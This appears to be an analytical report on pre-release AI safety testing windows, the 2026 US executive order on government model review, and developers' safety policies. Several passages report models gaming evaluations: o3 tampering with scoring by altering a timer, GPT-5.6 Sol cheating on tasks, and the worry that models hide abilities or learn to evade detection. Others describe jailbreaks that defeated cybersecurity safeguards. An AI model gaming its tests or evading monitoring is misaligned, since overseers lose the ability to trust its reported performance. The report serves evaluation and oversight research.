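On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and testing groups only days to assess its newest models. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), they described less thorough testing, with fewer resources and less time for reducing risks. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," said one current tester, who called the change reckless.

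The sources attributed the hurry to competition. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* names Meta, Google and xAI as the rivals OpenAI wanted to keep up with. It also relays a complaint that the testing lacked depth. OpenAI had promised to train models further on specialised data, for example about biology, to see how dangerous they could become if misused. The Financial Times reported that it had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini includes such a result for GPT-4o but for no newer model.

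OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. No standard requires developers to do the extra training. OpenAI says it follows best practice and documents what it does.

The contrast between six months and a few days probably overstates the change for any one tester, because the six months seem to cover the whole GPT-4 programme. METR also had more than a few days with o3, the model OpenAI was about to launch. It published its o3 report five days after the Financial Times story, having worked on the model for at least 15 days, more than twice as long as on GPT-4.5. However, METR was testing earlier checkpoints, and the people who spoke to the newspaper may have been waiting for a version closer to the final one.

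The report is still useful evidence about motive because the short deadlines applied to OpenAI's own staff, and the company has no secrets to protect from them. However, the report relies on only eight unnamed people describing one company, and OpenAI could have hurried its own testers for a different reason than it hurried outsiders.

Fifteen months later, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The claim is hard to check because Axios names neither the testers nor the models. Windows of about a week were already common in 2024 and 2025, so the testers may have been comparing 2026 with the longer windows of mid-2025. METR had four weeks with GPT-5, and other evaluators had shorter windows afterward. Both facts would fit that explanation, but the table has too few entries for any one evaluator to confirm a trend.

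Besides time pressure, Axios described the high cost of building tests that can still challenge a strong model, which longer access would not cover. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, Canal would have to buy information about such flaws on a market where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. One frontier developer suggested letting its model search the open internet for new flaws instead.

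Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes the short windows, limited interfaces and costly benchmarks to the fact that developers let evaluators in voluntarily. On this view, evaluators have little bargaining power, so developers give them little time, computing power or information. That would explain why windows stay short even though METR, UK AISI and others keep asking for more time. It does not explain which of the three a developer would be most reluctant to give.

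### What short windows did to the findings

The best-known argument for long testing comes from GPT-4, which had the longest testing period in the table. One tester told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous abilities emerged only two months into testing. Hardly any of the later testing periods lasted that long. But the account is anonymous and does not identify the abilities, and the testers in 2022 were inventing their methods as they went. An evaluator with finished tests should find the same things faster today. The account is a reason to doubt a clean result after one week, but it does not establish how long testing now needs to take.

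o1-preview is better documented. METR had it for six days and its smaller sibling, o1-mini, for twelve. At the end METR could not confidently set an upper limit on what the models could do. Their scores rose substantially after a little work on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out a task in steps, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. A model that fails because the scaffold mishandles its commands gets the same zero as a model that cannot do the task. Until somebody has sorted one kind of failure from the other, the score is a minimum.

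Evaluators who run out of time usually miss abilities rather than report ones that do not exist, so a short testing window tends to make a model look safer than it is. A developer can benefit from this without intending it. The public also learns least from hurried tests when a model works in a new way, because old scaffolds and prompts fit it worst. One such model was o1-preview, OpenAI's first to reason at length before answering.

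With o3, more time would have solved only part of the problem. METR found that the model tried to cheat in about 1% of its attempts. In one task, which asks for faster code, it tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by altering the timer. METR then had to consider whether o3 might also be hiding abilities. It saw no sign of this in the model's outputs, but hidden abilities might not be visible there. Another week of reading outputs would not have settled the question, because METR thought that reliable detection would probably require access to the model's internal reasoning. METR also held that tests of a finished model can support only limited assurances, however long they last.

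Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo concluded that the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment. Of the cases on record, this one most directly links a short schedule to a missing result. The previous autumn, Anthropic had also acknowledged that outside testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was done on "fairly short notice".

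Evaluators can also run out of time after finding a problem. UK AISI got past the cybersecurity safeguards of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI changed them in response. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute then could not properly test whether the final configuration worked before the model's release. OpenAI said other outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity attack, but the public could not check this claim.

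Each round of retesting after a repair almost always delays the launch, because an evaluator cannot check a repair before it exists, and by then the developer may have little other work left to do during the wait. A developer short of time therefore has its strongest reason to stop testing when an auditor would want to look again.

The same number of days probably allows less testing than it used to. METR estimated that o3 could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half. Its lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours. Longer tasks take a model more time and computing power, so evaluators can repeat them fewer times. UK AISI ran its 32-step simulation of an attack on a company network ten times with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model completed it seven times. With so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

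### GPT-5.6 Sol as a test case

If developers worry more about delay than disclosure, they might show evaluators more and more while keeping the number of days fixed. GPT-5.6 Sol is a good case to check because OpenAI gave outside testers unusually deep access to it.

For o3, METR evaluated earlier checkpoints and saw a subset of OpenAI's internal results. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it had the final checkpoint, raw reasoning traces and the "railfree" version, which lacks the usual safeguards, and OpenAI also told it about incidents of misbehaviour inside the company. Access had already begun to widen with GPT-5. According to OpenAI, some testers had models with fewer safeguards and others could read the reasoning directly. UK AISI's access also grew quickly. It could read the full reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol but not of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released only months before. When it attacked the safeguards,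 it could also see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and, in real time, how the filters classified each message.

The number of days METR had is unknown. It does not appear in METR's report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) or the July card. METR published its findings on 26 June, the day OpenAI opened the model to a small group of partners in a staged start requested by the US government. The private red teams had begun on 3 June, but METR was doing a different job and may have started on another date. Access grew deeper, so the first half of the pattern holds, but the second half remains unproven. The private red teams' time also grew, to more than a month.

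Deep access allowed METR to reach a conclusion that its own measurements could not support. Discarding the cheating attempts did not fix the measurement, because it left no data for several of the longest tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR learned more from the incidents that OpenAI had shared. The model's misbehaviour was fairly open, and OpenAI had caught and reported it, which METR took as a sign that the company would also catch something worse.

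More days could have improved the measurement somewhat. METR thinks that prompts and the wording of task instructions affect how often a model cheats, and with more time it could have rewritten them and closed loopholes in the tests. But its tasks are too short to measure a model this strong reliably, and writing longer ones is a separate project that an evaluator would have to finish before a launch window opened. METR also warned that a future model might misbehave less only because it had learned to avoid detection. In METR's view, an ordinary pre-release test cannot rule this out without deep access to the company's internal systems.

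OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, 13 days after the preview. The June card has results from METR, SecureBio, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular, and the July card adds a large set of results from UK AISI. The staged launch seems to have made time for testing while setting OpenAI back less than a full delay would have, since some customers were already using the model.

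Two later arrangements make it easier to distinguish limits on time from limits on depth of access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a METR team employee-like access in October 2026 that does not depend on a launch date. Like METR's pilot with four developers earlier in the year, this fits the time explanation. At OpenAI, Apollo Research had a four-month pilot, many times longer than any window it is known to have had before a launch. Yet EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's complaint that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, perhaps so far that Apollo could not determine whether the models can act against users. An imminent launch could not explain this restriction, but secrecy could, as could the staff time that access requires or a wish to avoid an unwelcome finding.

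### More releases, smaller steps

Counting days per release can mislead when releases come closer together. OpenAI published system cards or updates on 9 July, 6 August, 3 September, 7 October, 26 October and 17 November 2026, the last being the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The gaps between them average 26 days, while a review of 20 business days takes 28 calendar days. If the whole review took place after a model was otherwise ready for release, each model would reach customers at about the time its successor was ready.

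The number of releases per year need not fall, because evaluators could review one model while the developer built the next. But every model would come out about a month late, and a month is now most of the time between OpenAI's releases. The same delay would have taken up a small share of GPT-4's useful life, but it could eliminate nearly all of a newer model's advantage over the one before it. Faster releases therefore make each day of delay more harmful to the developer, even if nothing else in the market changes.

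A long review is also harder to justify when each release is a smaller step. The August release, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), gave free ChatGPT users a new default model and paying users an improved version of GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-6.1 Terra in October, OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead of a separate card. AEF-1 applies its 20-business-day figure only to substantially novel systems, and few people would insist on a month of testing for a minor update.

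Evaluators also carry knowledge from one release to the next. According to the table, METR had a total of 57 to 63 days in 2025 with four OpenAI releases, from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting its three weeks of testing for GPT-5. Testers reportedly found GPT-4's hidden abilities after two months, which is about as long. Adding the periods together favors the developers, because METR had to start over on whatever was new in each model, but it could reuse its scaffolds and its understanding of how these models fail.

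If each update is too minor to need a full review, a model may gradually become very different from the last version that anyone examined thoroughly. Evaluators would need some way to measure the total change since that version, and a developer has little reason to volunteer that the change has become large.

The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra earlier in 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. The company evidently thought the delay worthwhile when it judged the danger itself. It may therefore resist an audit's delay because someone else decides when the delay ends, rather than because of the lost days.

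### Automated and continuous testing

In 2025, Heidecke argued that automation lets testers do more in less time. This argument has become more plausible as developers have put more computing power into automated testing. OpenAI used over 700,000 A100 GPU-hours to search GPT-5.6 for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat the safeguards across many different harmful requests. A single A100, a standard AI chip, would have needed about 80 years.

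The search led to fixes whose effect OpenAI could measure. With nothing blocking it, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 83.6% of the time on a set of hacking tasks, and 83.0% of the time under the best universal jailbreak the search found. With the safeguards switched on, the same jailbreak succeeded in 10% of tasks at first, and in none after OpenAI made further changes.

Developers also keep testing after launch and reuse what they learn. OpenAI works with the same private red teams over many launches so that they do not start from scratch each time, and it says it mitigated everything they found in GPT-5.6 before the release. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and then attacked the model with newer automated tools. On this argument, the days before one launch are a small part of continuous testing, so an outside evaluator's three-day or eight-day window matters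 less than it appears to.

UK AISI's results on the same model are the best test of the argument. Over several rounds, UK AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved its defences. In every round UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking, often within hours, and some of them allowed long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. OpenAI worked to fix each one, but UK AISI expects that more testing would turn up similar ones. Skilled outsiders were evidently still needed after a very large automated search.

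However, this does not clearly support a longer window. The attackers needed hours, and most of the time went on repairs and checking them. If every round uncovers a new jailbreak, no fixed number of days will guarantee a clean result. A developer can reasonably ask what a fourth week would establish that the first had not. An evaluator can answer that each round removed a real weakness before criminals could use it, and that more days allow more rounds before launch.

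Automation helps least with questions that nobody has yet turned into a test. METR had trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol because it had to decide what to count as cheating, and Apollo had trouble with Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed did not exist. In both cases, people had to think about unfamiliar behaviour, and more computing power does not replace the time that takes.

Continuous testing answers the complaint about short windows only if outsiders take part. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside evaluators need the same access as employees to do so. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would let outside groups assess models during training, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, notes that the company named no partner and set no terms of access.

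## The 2026 US dispute over 90, 30 or 14 days

In the spring of 2026, US officials and AI companies bargained over how many days the government should have with a new model before its release. The two public versions of the resulting presidential order use the same wording to protect developers' secrets and differ mainly in the number of days. The episode therefore distinguishes objections about time from objections about secrecy better than the records of access windows do.

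### From 90 days to 30

The order was a response to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company had shared it with only a small group of organisations. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes weeks of negotiation between government departments, which produced a draft allowing companies to voluntarily let national security agencies test their most advanced models for up to 90 days before release. Officials briefed the leading companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI indicated they favoured the scheme.

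ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* cites a CNN report that some companies had asked for 14 days instead of 90. An AFP story in The Standard attributes the same figure to The Information and other outlets. None of these accounts names the companies.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but he called off the ceremony hours before it began, when some of the invited executives were already on their way to Washington. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which sets the period at up to 30 days.

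WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* attributes Trump's change of mind to senior aides, who argued that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had also argued this, saying their models would only become more powerful. Trump approved the new text on the night of 1 June, believing that a 30-day window had enough industry support. NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release* calls the 30-day window a compromise between 90 and 14 days, though it is much closer to 14.

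### What changed in the text

Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints the full May draft, and the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the signed text. In both versions, the days are counted back from the date a model is released to "other trusted partners", meaning outside organisations that get it early.

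| Subject | Unsigned draft, May | Order signed on 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Length of government access | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Counted back from | Planned release to "other trusted partners" | Same |
| Protection of secrets | "Appropriate" rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure | Same |
| Licensing | Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit | Same |
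| Who decides which models count | Director of the National Security Agency, after classified tests | Same |
| Officials consulted | Include the director of NIST | Include the secretary of commerce, through that director |

The remaining differences are in wording, such as "Federal Government" in place of "U.S. Government". LaCasse also finds, in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, that the signed order is nearly identical to the draft except for the review period.

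Some reports credit the final talks with more than the shorter window. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March, won that change, according to a source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*. The source says Sacks also kept the framework voluntary while others pushed to make it compulsory, and limited it to advanced models. Another source told Axios that Sacks and a White House economic official had pushed for the ban on licensing. But the leaked draft was already voluntary, covered only the most capable models, and contained the ban, so of these points only the shorter window is a change between the two texts. Sacks may have won the others earlier or defended them against late proposals.

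### Days changed while secrecy stayed the same

In a natural experiment, events outside a researcher's control change one condition and leave the others alone. Here, the time allowed changed. If fear of exposure drove the resistance, the two texts should have been received in much the same way. Instead, the 90-day text failed and the 30-day text passed, as the time explanation predicts.

The reported complaints also fit the view that time is the obstacle. Companies and Sacks warned that 90 days would be too burdensome for a rapidly changing industry, according to WIRED. Gold's *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* reports that several industry sources told CNN many companies wanted a shorter review because models develop so fast. OpenAI's later releases were 26 days apart on average, so a 90-day review would have lasted longer than three such gaps, and a 14-day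 review about half of one.

The draft's confidentiality clause did not settle the dispute, since companies still objected. However, nobody offered them a version without the clause, so it may still have been important to them. They might have refused even 14 days if government testers had been free to pass on what they learned.

The companies may also have won the argument about secrecy earlier. Officials had rewritten the text several times before it leaked, and the clause lists insider risk and intellectual property separately, which suggests somebody had pressed for detail. If secrecy was settled by mid-May, the last round would have been about the number of days, whatever the companies cared about most.

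Secrecy did not stay perfectly constant either, because a longer review exposes more. If the chance of a leak is proportional to the length of the review, cutting the review by two-thirds also cuts the expected loss from a leak by two-thirds. A developer that feared only leaks would therefore also have preferred the signed order.

None of the reported objections was about leaks. This weakens the secrecy explanation but doesn't rule it out, because companies choose arguments to suit the listener. A warning about losing ground to China was more likely to move Trump than doubts about whether the government could keep secrets.

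### Other reasons for the cancelled signing

The outcome of this experiment was whether the president signed, which is only an indirect measure of what developers wanted. Trump told reporters that the draft "gets in the way" of the American lead over China, and that it could have been a "blocker". That is an argument about the country's speed. It resembles the prediction that a one-sided review is a greater disadvantage than a shared one, since Chinese developers would not have had to wait. But Trump did not specify which "aspects" of the draft were the problem, and the same complaint could apply to almost any rule. One source told Axios, in *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". If that were his only reason, he would probably have refused 30 days too.

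Sacks gave reasons of both kinds. According to press accounts, he told Trump that the review would slow innovation and help China, and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Kahn cites a Politico report that Sacks feared a licensing regime in practice, which would slow the release of new models. The ban on licensing cannot fully remove this fear, because a future president can replace an executive order. But both versions contain the same ban, so fear of licensing does not by itself explain why one was acceptable and the other was not. It could still explain the preference for a shorter period, since a compulsory 30-day review would harm companies less than a compulsory 90-day one.

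A technology industry source questioned why the Treasury should lead the work of finding and fixing flaws, which the government's cybersecurity agency and NIST usually do, but the Treasury kept its role in the signed order. The source told Axios it was also unclear whether a company sharing a model with Washington for up to 90 days could give it to allied governments for their own tests during that time. The signed order leaves this open, but a shorter period makes the answer less important.

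The cancellation may also have had a trivial cause. Gizmodo cites reports that leading chief executives could not attend the ceremony and planned to send deputies. If that was the reason, the cancellation does not help show whether the obstacle to audits is time or secrecy.

It is unclear which developers objected. The Washington Post reported that last-minute calls from Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta persuaded Trump not to sign. Musk called this false, saying that he still did not know what the order contained and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said that Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump only afterwards. But Axios' sources placed all three conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, before the cancellation became public.

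The conflict matters because Meta and xAI were trailing Anthropic and OpenAI. If the Post is right, Meta and xAI fought hardest against a review that would have applied to the leaders first. A simple model of a race predicts the opposite, because followers gain when only the leader has to wait. Perhaps Meta and xAI expected their own models to qualify for review soon, or disliked regulation regardless of whom it applied to.

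The leaders welcomed the final order. Anthropic called it "an important step", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it "gets the balance right". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also supported it. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already favoured the voluntary scheme when the period was 90 days, so their support for the order is weak evidence that the cut to 30 days mattered to them. It may have mattered more to companies that never spoke publicly.

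### What the order asks of developers

Executive Order 14409 does not require developers to submit anything. Those that take part may offer the government 30 days, or five, because the order sets a maximum and no minimum. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's note to clients, finds no government veto in the text and concludes that developers keep control of their release dates. The firm expects careful negotiation over trade secrets, model weights and the length of the window. The identical secrecy clauses therefore promised protection, but its terms had not yet been settled.

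The order counts the 30 days back from a model's planned release to trusted partners, although many news reports describe the period as 30 days before public release. If a company plans to give a model to partners on 1 September and to the public on 15 September, the government's access could begin as early as 2 August, 44 days before the public launch. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* notes that the order never defines trusted partners, so the starting point of the count is also partly open to negotiation.

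The draft's 90 days were also a maximum in a voluntary scheme, so a company could have offered 14 days and stayed within its terms. Bargaining over the number made sense only if companies expected officials to ask for the full period and treat anything less as a refusal to cooperate. The worry about delay thus depended partly on the worry about licensing, since the 90 days would delay a company's release only to the extent that it felt unable to refuse them.

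The shorter period did not resolve other concerns. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review may be too short to find some risks, that participating companies could face probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and safety tests, and that government systems holding these details could attract attackers. Customers may also face delays. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, tell companies that rely on frontier models to plan for later access to new ones.

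### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

The government asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 before writing the framework that the order called for. By late June, OpenAI had been previewing the model with officials for about a month, including in meetings Altman held at the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). On 24 June, Altman told staff in a memo that the government wanted to start with a short list of partners and would be "approving access customer by customer" (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, 2026). The request came from the White House's cyber and science policy offices. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

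On 26 June, OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies. It had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI sent the government names and received feedback. CAISI tested the model during the preview, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions.

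Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the end of the restrictions cites a source who said on 7 July, 11 days into the preview, that the administration had cleared a broad launch. OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

A White House official rejected the word "clearance", saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when to release. Other evidence suggests that OpenAI had less freedom. Techopedia relays a report that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called Altman to warn against a public release without prior approval. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, described an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. These accounts help explain why the companies bargained over a voluntary maximum, since it might not stay voluntary in practice.

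The government's request did not necessarily delay the release by the full 13 days. Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI planned two more weeks of human testing before the launch, which would have ended almost exactly on the actual release date. If OpenAI would have waited for those tests anyway, the request caused very little delay. If it would otherwise have launched to everyone on 26 June, most customers got access 13 days later because of the request. OpenAI said that a staggered rollout was not its preferred way to release models, which suggests some real delay but does not show how much.

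OpenAI's rivals used the delay unequally. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Meta and SpaceXAI, Musk's company, both updated their models in the week of OpenAI's launch. But OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, was also restricted. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that, hours after OpenAI announced its preview, Anthropic said the administration had approved a limited release of its own strongest cybersecurity model. The two leaders therefore partly shared the delay, which should have made it easier for each to bear.

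OpenAI complained in public about lost access and did not mention secrets. It wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses and defenders of computer systems. After the release, Altman said that the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth", and called the government's technical abilities "impressive". He has reason to be polite, since he will need the same officials' goodwill for the next release. Still, the changes suggest that the review found something to improve, which offsets some of the delay.

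Without an agreed review, a company can have to suspend a model it has already released, as Anthropic did in the same month. It released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, on 9 June. According to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Amazon reportedly found a way past those safeguards, and the government then barred foreigners from the model on 12 June. Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

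The model was offline for about 19 days, longer than OpenAI's whole preview, and customers had already begun to use it. A review before launch might have caught the weakness with less disruption, although testers with 30 days could also have missed it. Both companies afterwards asked for a repeatable process. They had learned that officials could stop a model without setting a timetable, and a review of known length may seem less disruptive by comparison.

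### The unpublished August framework

Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was final but did not release the text (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others the next day. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that those companies agreed to it. The text was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about the framework. Nearly all the available detail therefore comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

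By these accounts, the review lasts up to 30 days and covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose risks to national security. The framework does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies conduct the review. They hold the models in high-security environments and log who uses them, according to Axios' *Scoop*. These measures protect secrets, so the government evidently still took the risk of disclosure seriously after the dispute over days ended.

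Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This makes the tests more informative, but it leaves less development work to overlap with the review, so more of the review delays the release. If work can continue during the review, a 90-day review that begins with 80 days of work left delays the release by 10 days, while a 30-day review that begins with five days of work left delays it by 25. The amount of work left when the review begins can thus affect the delay more than the review length set in the order.

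The framework may also restrict a company's own use of its model. Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's staff, but the phrase could describe a narrower rule about who may handle the copy that the government is testing.

If Nolan is right, a month of review also slows the developer's own research. That would be a much larger concession than anything in the text of the order, and the companies' agreement would be hard to reconcile with a strong fear of delay. They may have agreed because the rule is mild in practice, or because they felt unable to refuse.

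The framework does not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download, and it explicitly states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Companies with less advanced systems also seem likely to be left out. The review therefore falls on the closed models of a few leading American developers, while Chinese developers of open models, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, remain free to launch. In the decision rule's terms, the leaders face a one-sided delay relative to these Chinese rivals and a shared delay relative to each other.

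The exclusion is odd on safety grounds, because a developer cannot recall an open model after release. Nolan reports that companies trying to catch up may gain from having fewer obligations, but that some developers of open models fear customers will prefer closed products that seem to have the government's approval. If they are right, a review would bring a developer some benefit as well as delay.

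### How many days the reviews have taken

Only one release since the order has enough public dates to measure, and even those dates mix testing with other things.

| Days | What the figure measures | How well established it is |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 | Maximum in the May draft | Leaked text, never in force |
| 14 | Companies' reported request | Unnamed sources, no company identified |
| Up to 30 | Maximum in the signed order | Official text |
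| About 30 | OpenAI's contact with officials before the GPT-5.6 preview | Press report; may not have included testing |
| 11 | From the GPT-5.6 preview to the reported go-ahead | One source; the White House denies giving any clearance |
| 13 | From the GPT-5.6 preview to general release | Both dates public |
| About 19 | Suspension of Fable 5 after release | Dates public, but this was a halt and not a review |
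| Unknown | US reviews of later models, including Mythos 5.1 | No length published |

The 13 days for GPT-5.6 are close to the 14 that companies reportedly wanted and less than half of the 30 that the order allows. But officials had known about the model for roughly a month before that, so they were involved for about six weeks. OpenAI's statement that it "previewed our plans and the models' capabilities" does not make clear whether officials could run their own tests in that first month. If they could, GPT-5.6 had a review somewhat longer than 30 days, most of which overlapped with OpenAI's other work. The 13-day period also predates the August framework, so later reviews may differ in length.

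OpenAI's later release dates do not fill the gap. Some releases came only 19 to 22 days after the previous one, but this does not rule out 30-day reviews, since a review can overlap with work on the next model. Smaller updates may also fall below the classified threshold and need no review.

The clearest later evidence is about which government tests a model first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model" and that the aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, which it had released only to a group of American organisations. The company said it was working with the government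 to extend access to foreign partners as quickly as possible.

In practice, this answered the question an industry source had raised in May about testing by allied governments. If an American review must finish before British testers can start, and the launch date stays fixed, each day of the review shortens the British access window by a day. A short window in the records after June 2026 is therefore weaker evidence about what the developer itself wanted.

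## What developers say and what access they grant

In Washington, companies complained mostly through unnamed sources and were trying to persuade the president. The companies' safety policies, their agreements with evaluators and the access they grant are better documented.

A developer that turns down an audit can cite the risk that thieves will copy the model's weights or that criminals will learn how to break its safeguards. Because these reasons sound like concern for other people, while complaining about a lost month of sales sounds greedy, companies probably talk more about secrecy, and less about time, than their real motives would justify.

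The dispute over the executive order showed that competition with China is a more useful argument for haste, because it lets a company present its hurry as a national interest. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave another respectable reason in a September 2026 essay. According to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), his strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to build defensive systems.

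A company's statements and actions are better evidence when they embarrass it or work against its interests. Two leading developers have acknowledged in writing that competition shapes their safety rules, which few companies would want to admit. These admissions still need to be read with some caution, because they also shift blame to rivals.

### Safety policies that allow for rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the company's tests and safeguards for dangerous abilities. Since April 2025, it has let OpenAI adjust its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

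Fear of exposure cannot explain this clause, because strong safeguards reveal no more about OpenAI to outsiders than weak ones do. The clause closely matches the race models, in which one team cuts its precautions because another has. But it covers safeguards, not audits, and safeguards have drawbacks besides the time they take. Filters block some legitimate requests, so a developer with strict filters can lose customers to a laxer one even if both launch on the same day.

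Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to stop training or releasing more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to TIME, Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

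Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could not achieve the strongest safeguards without the others. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense with competitors "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change inside the company, had begun doing so a year earlier, so no single launch deadline explains it.

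The same rewrite added regular risk reports, with outside reviewers for some of them. Anthropic dropped a promise that could have delayed it by months and accepted more scrutiny that does not delay launches, as a developer would if it minded delay more than exposure. In May 2026 METR (2026) published its view that part of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the sample size and framing of a survey that Anthropic had relied on.

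### Calls to slow down together

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that his first concern was AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, and that he called on the industry to slow down. Amodei also asked every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, which he described as the key step for checking any promise about pace. Anthropic committed to granting this access without waiting for the other companies.

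Kahn reports that Pachocki, in an essay published on 6 September, warned that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared safety standards, and wanted the companies' own safety policies to become compulsory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them.

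The September essays fit the prediction that developers mind a shared delay less than a one-sided one. So does the fact that Anthropic in February loosened its promise to pause alone, then seven months later called for a joint slowdown. However, the essays committed neither company to a particular number of days, and a company risks little by calling for everyone to slow down if it expects somebody to refuse.

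Competition law makes such a refusal more likely. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, which could include a pact to postpone products. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Companies that want to slow down together therefore have reason to ask the government for a promise or a law that protects them from antitrust prosecution.

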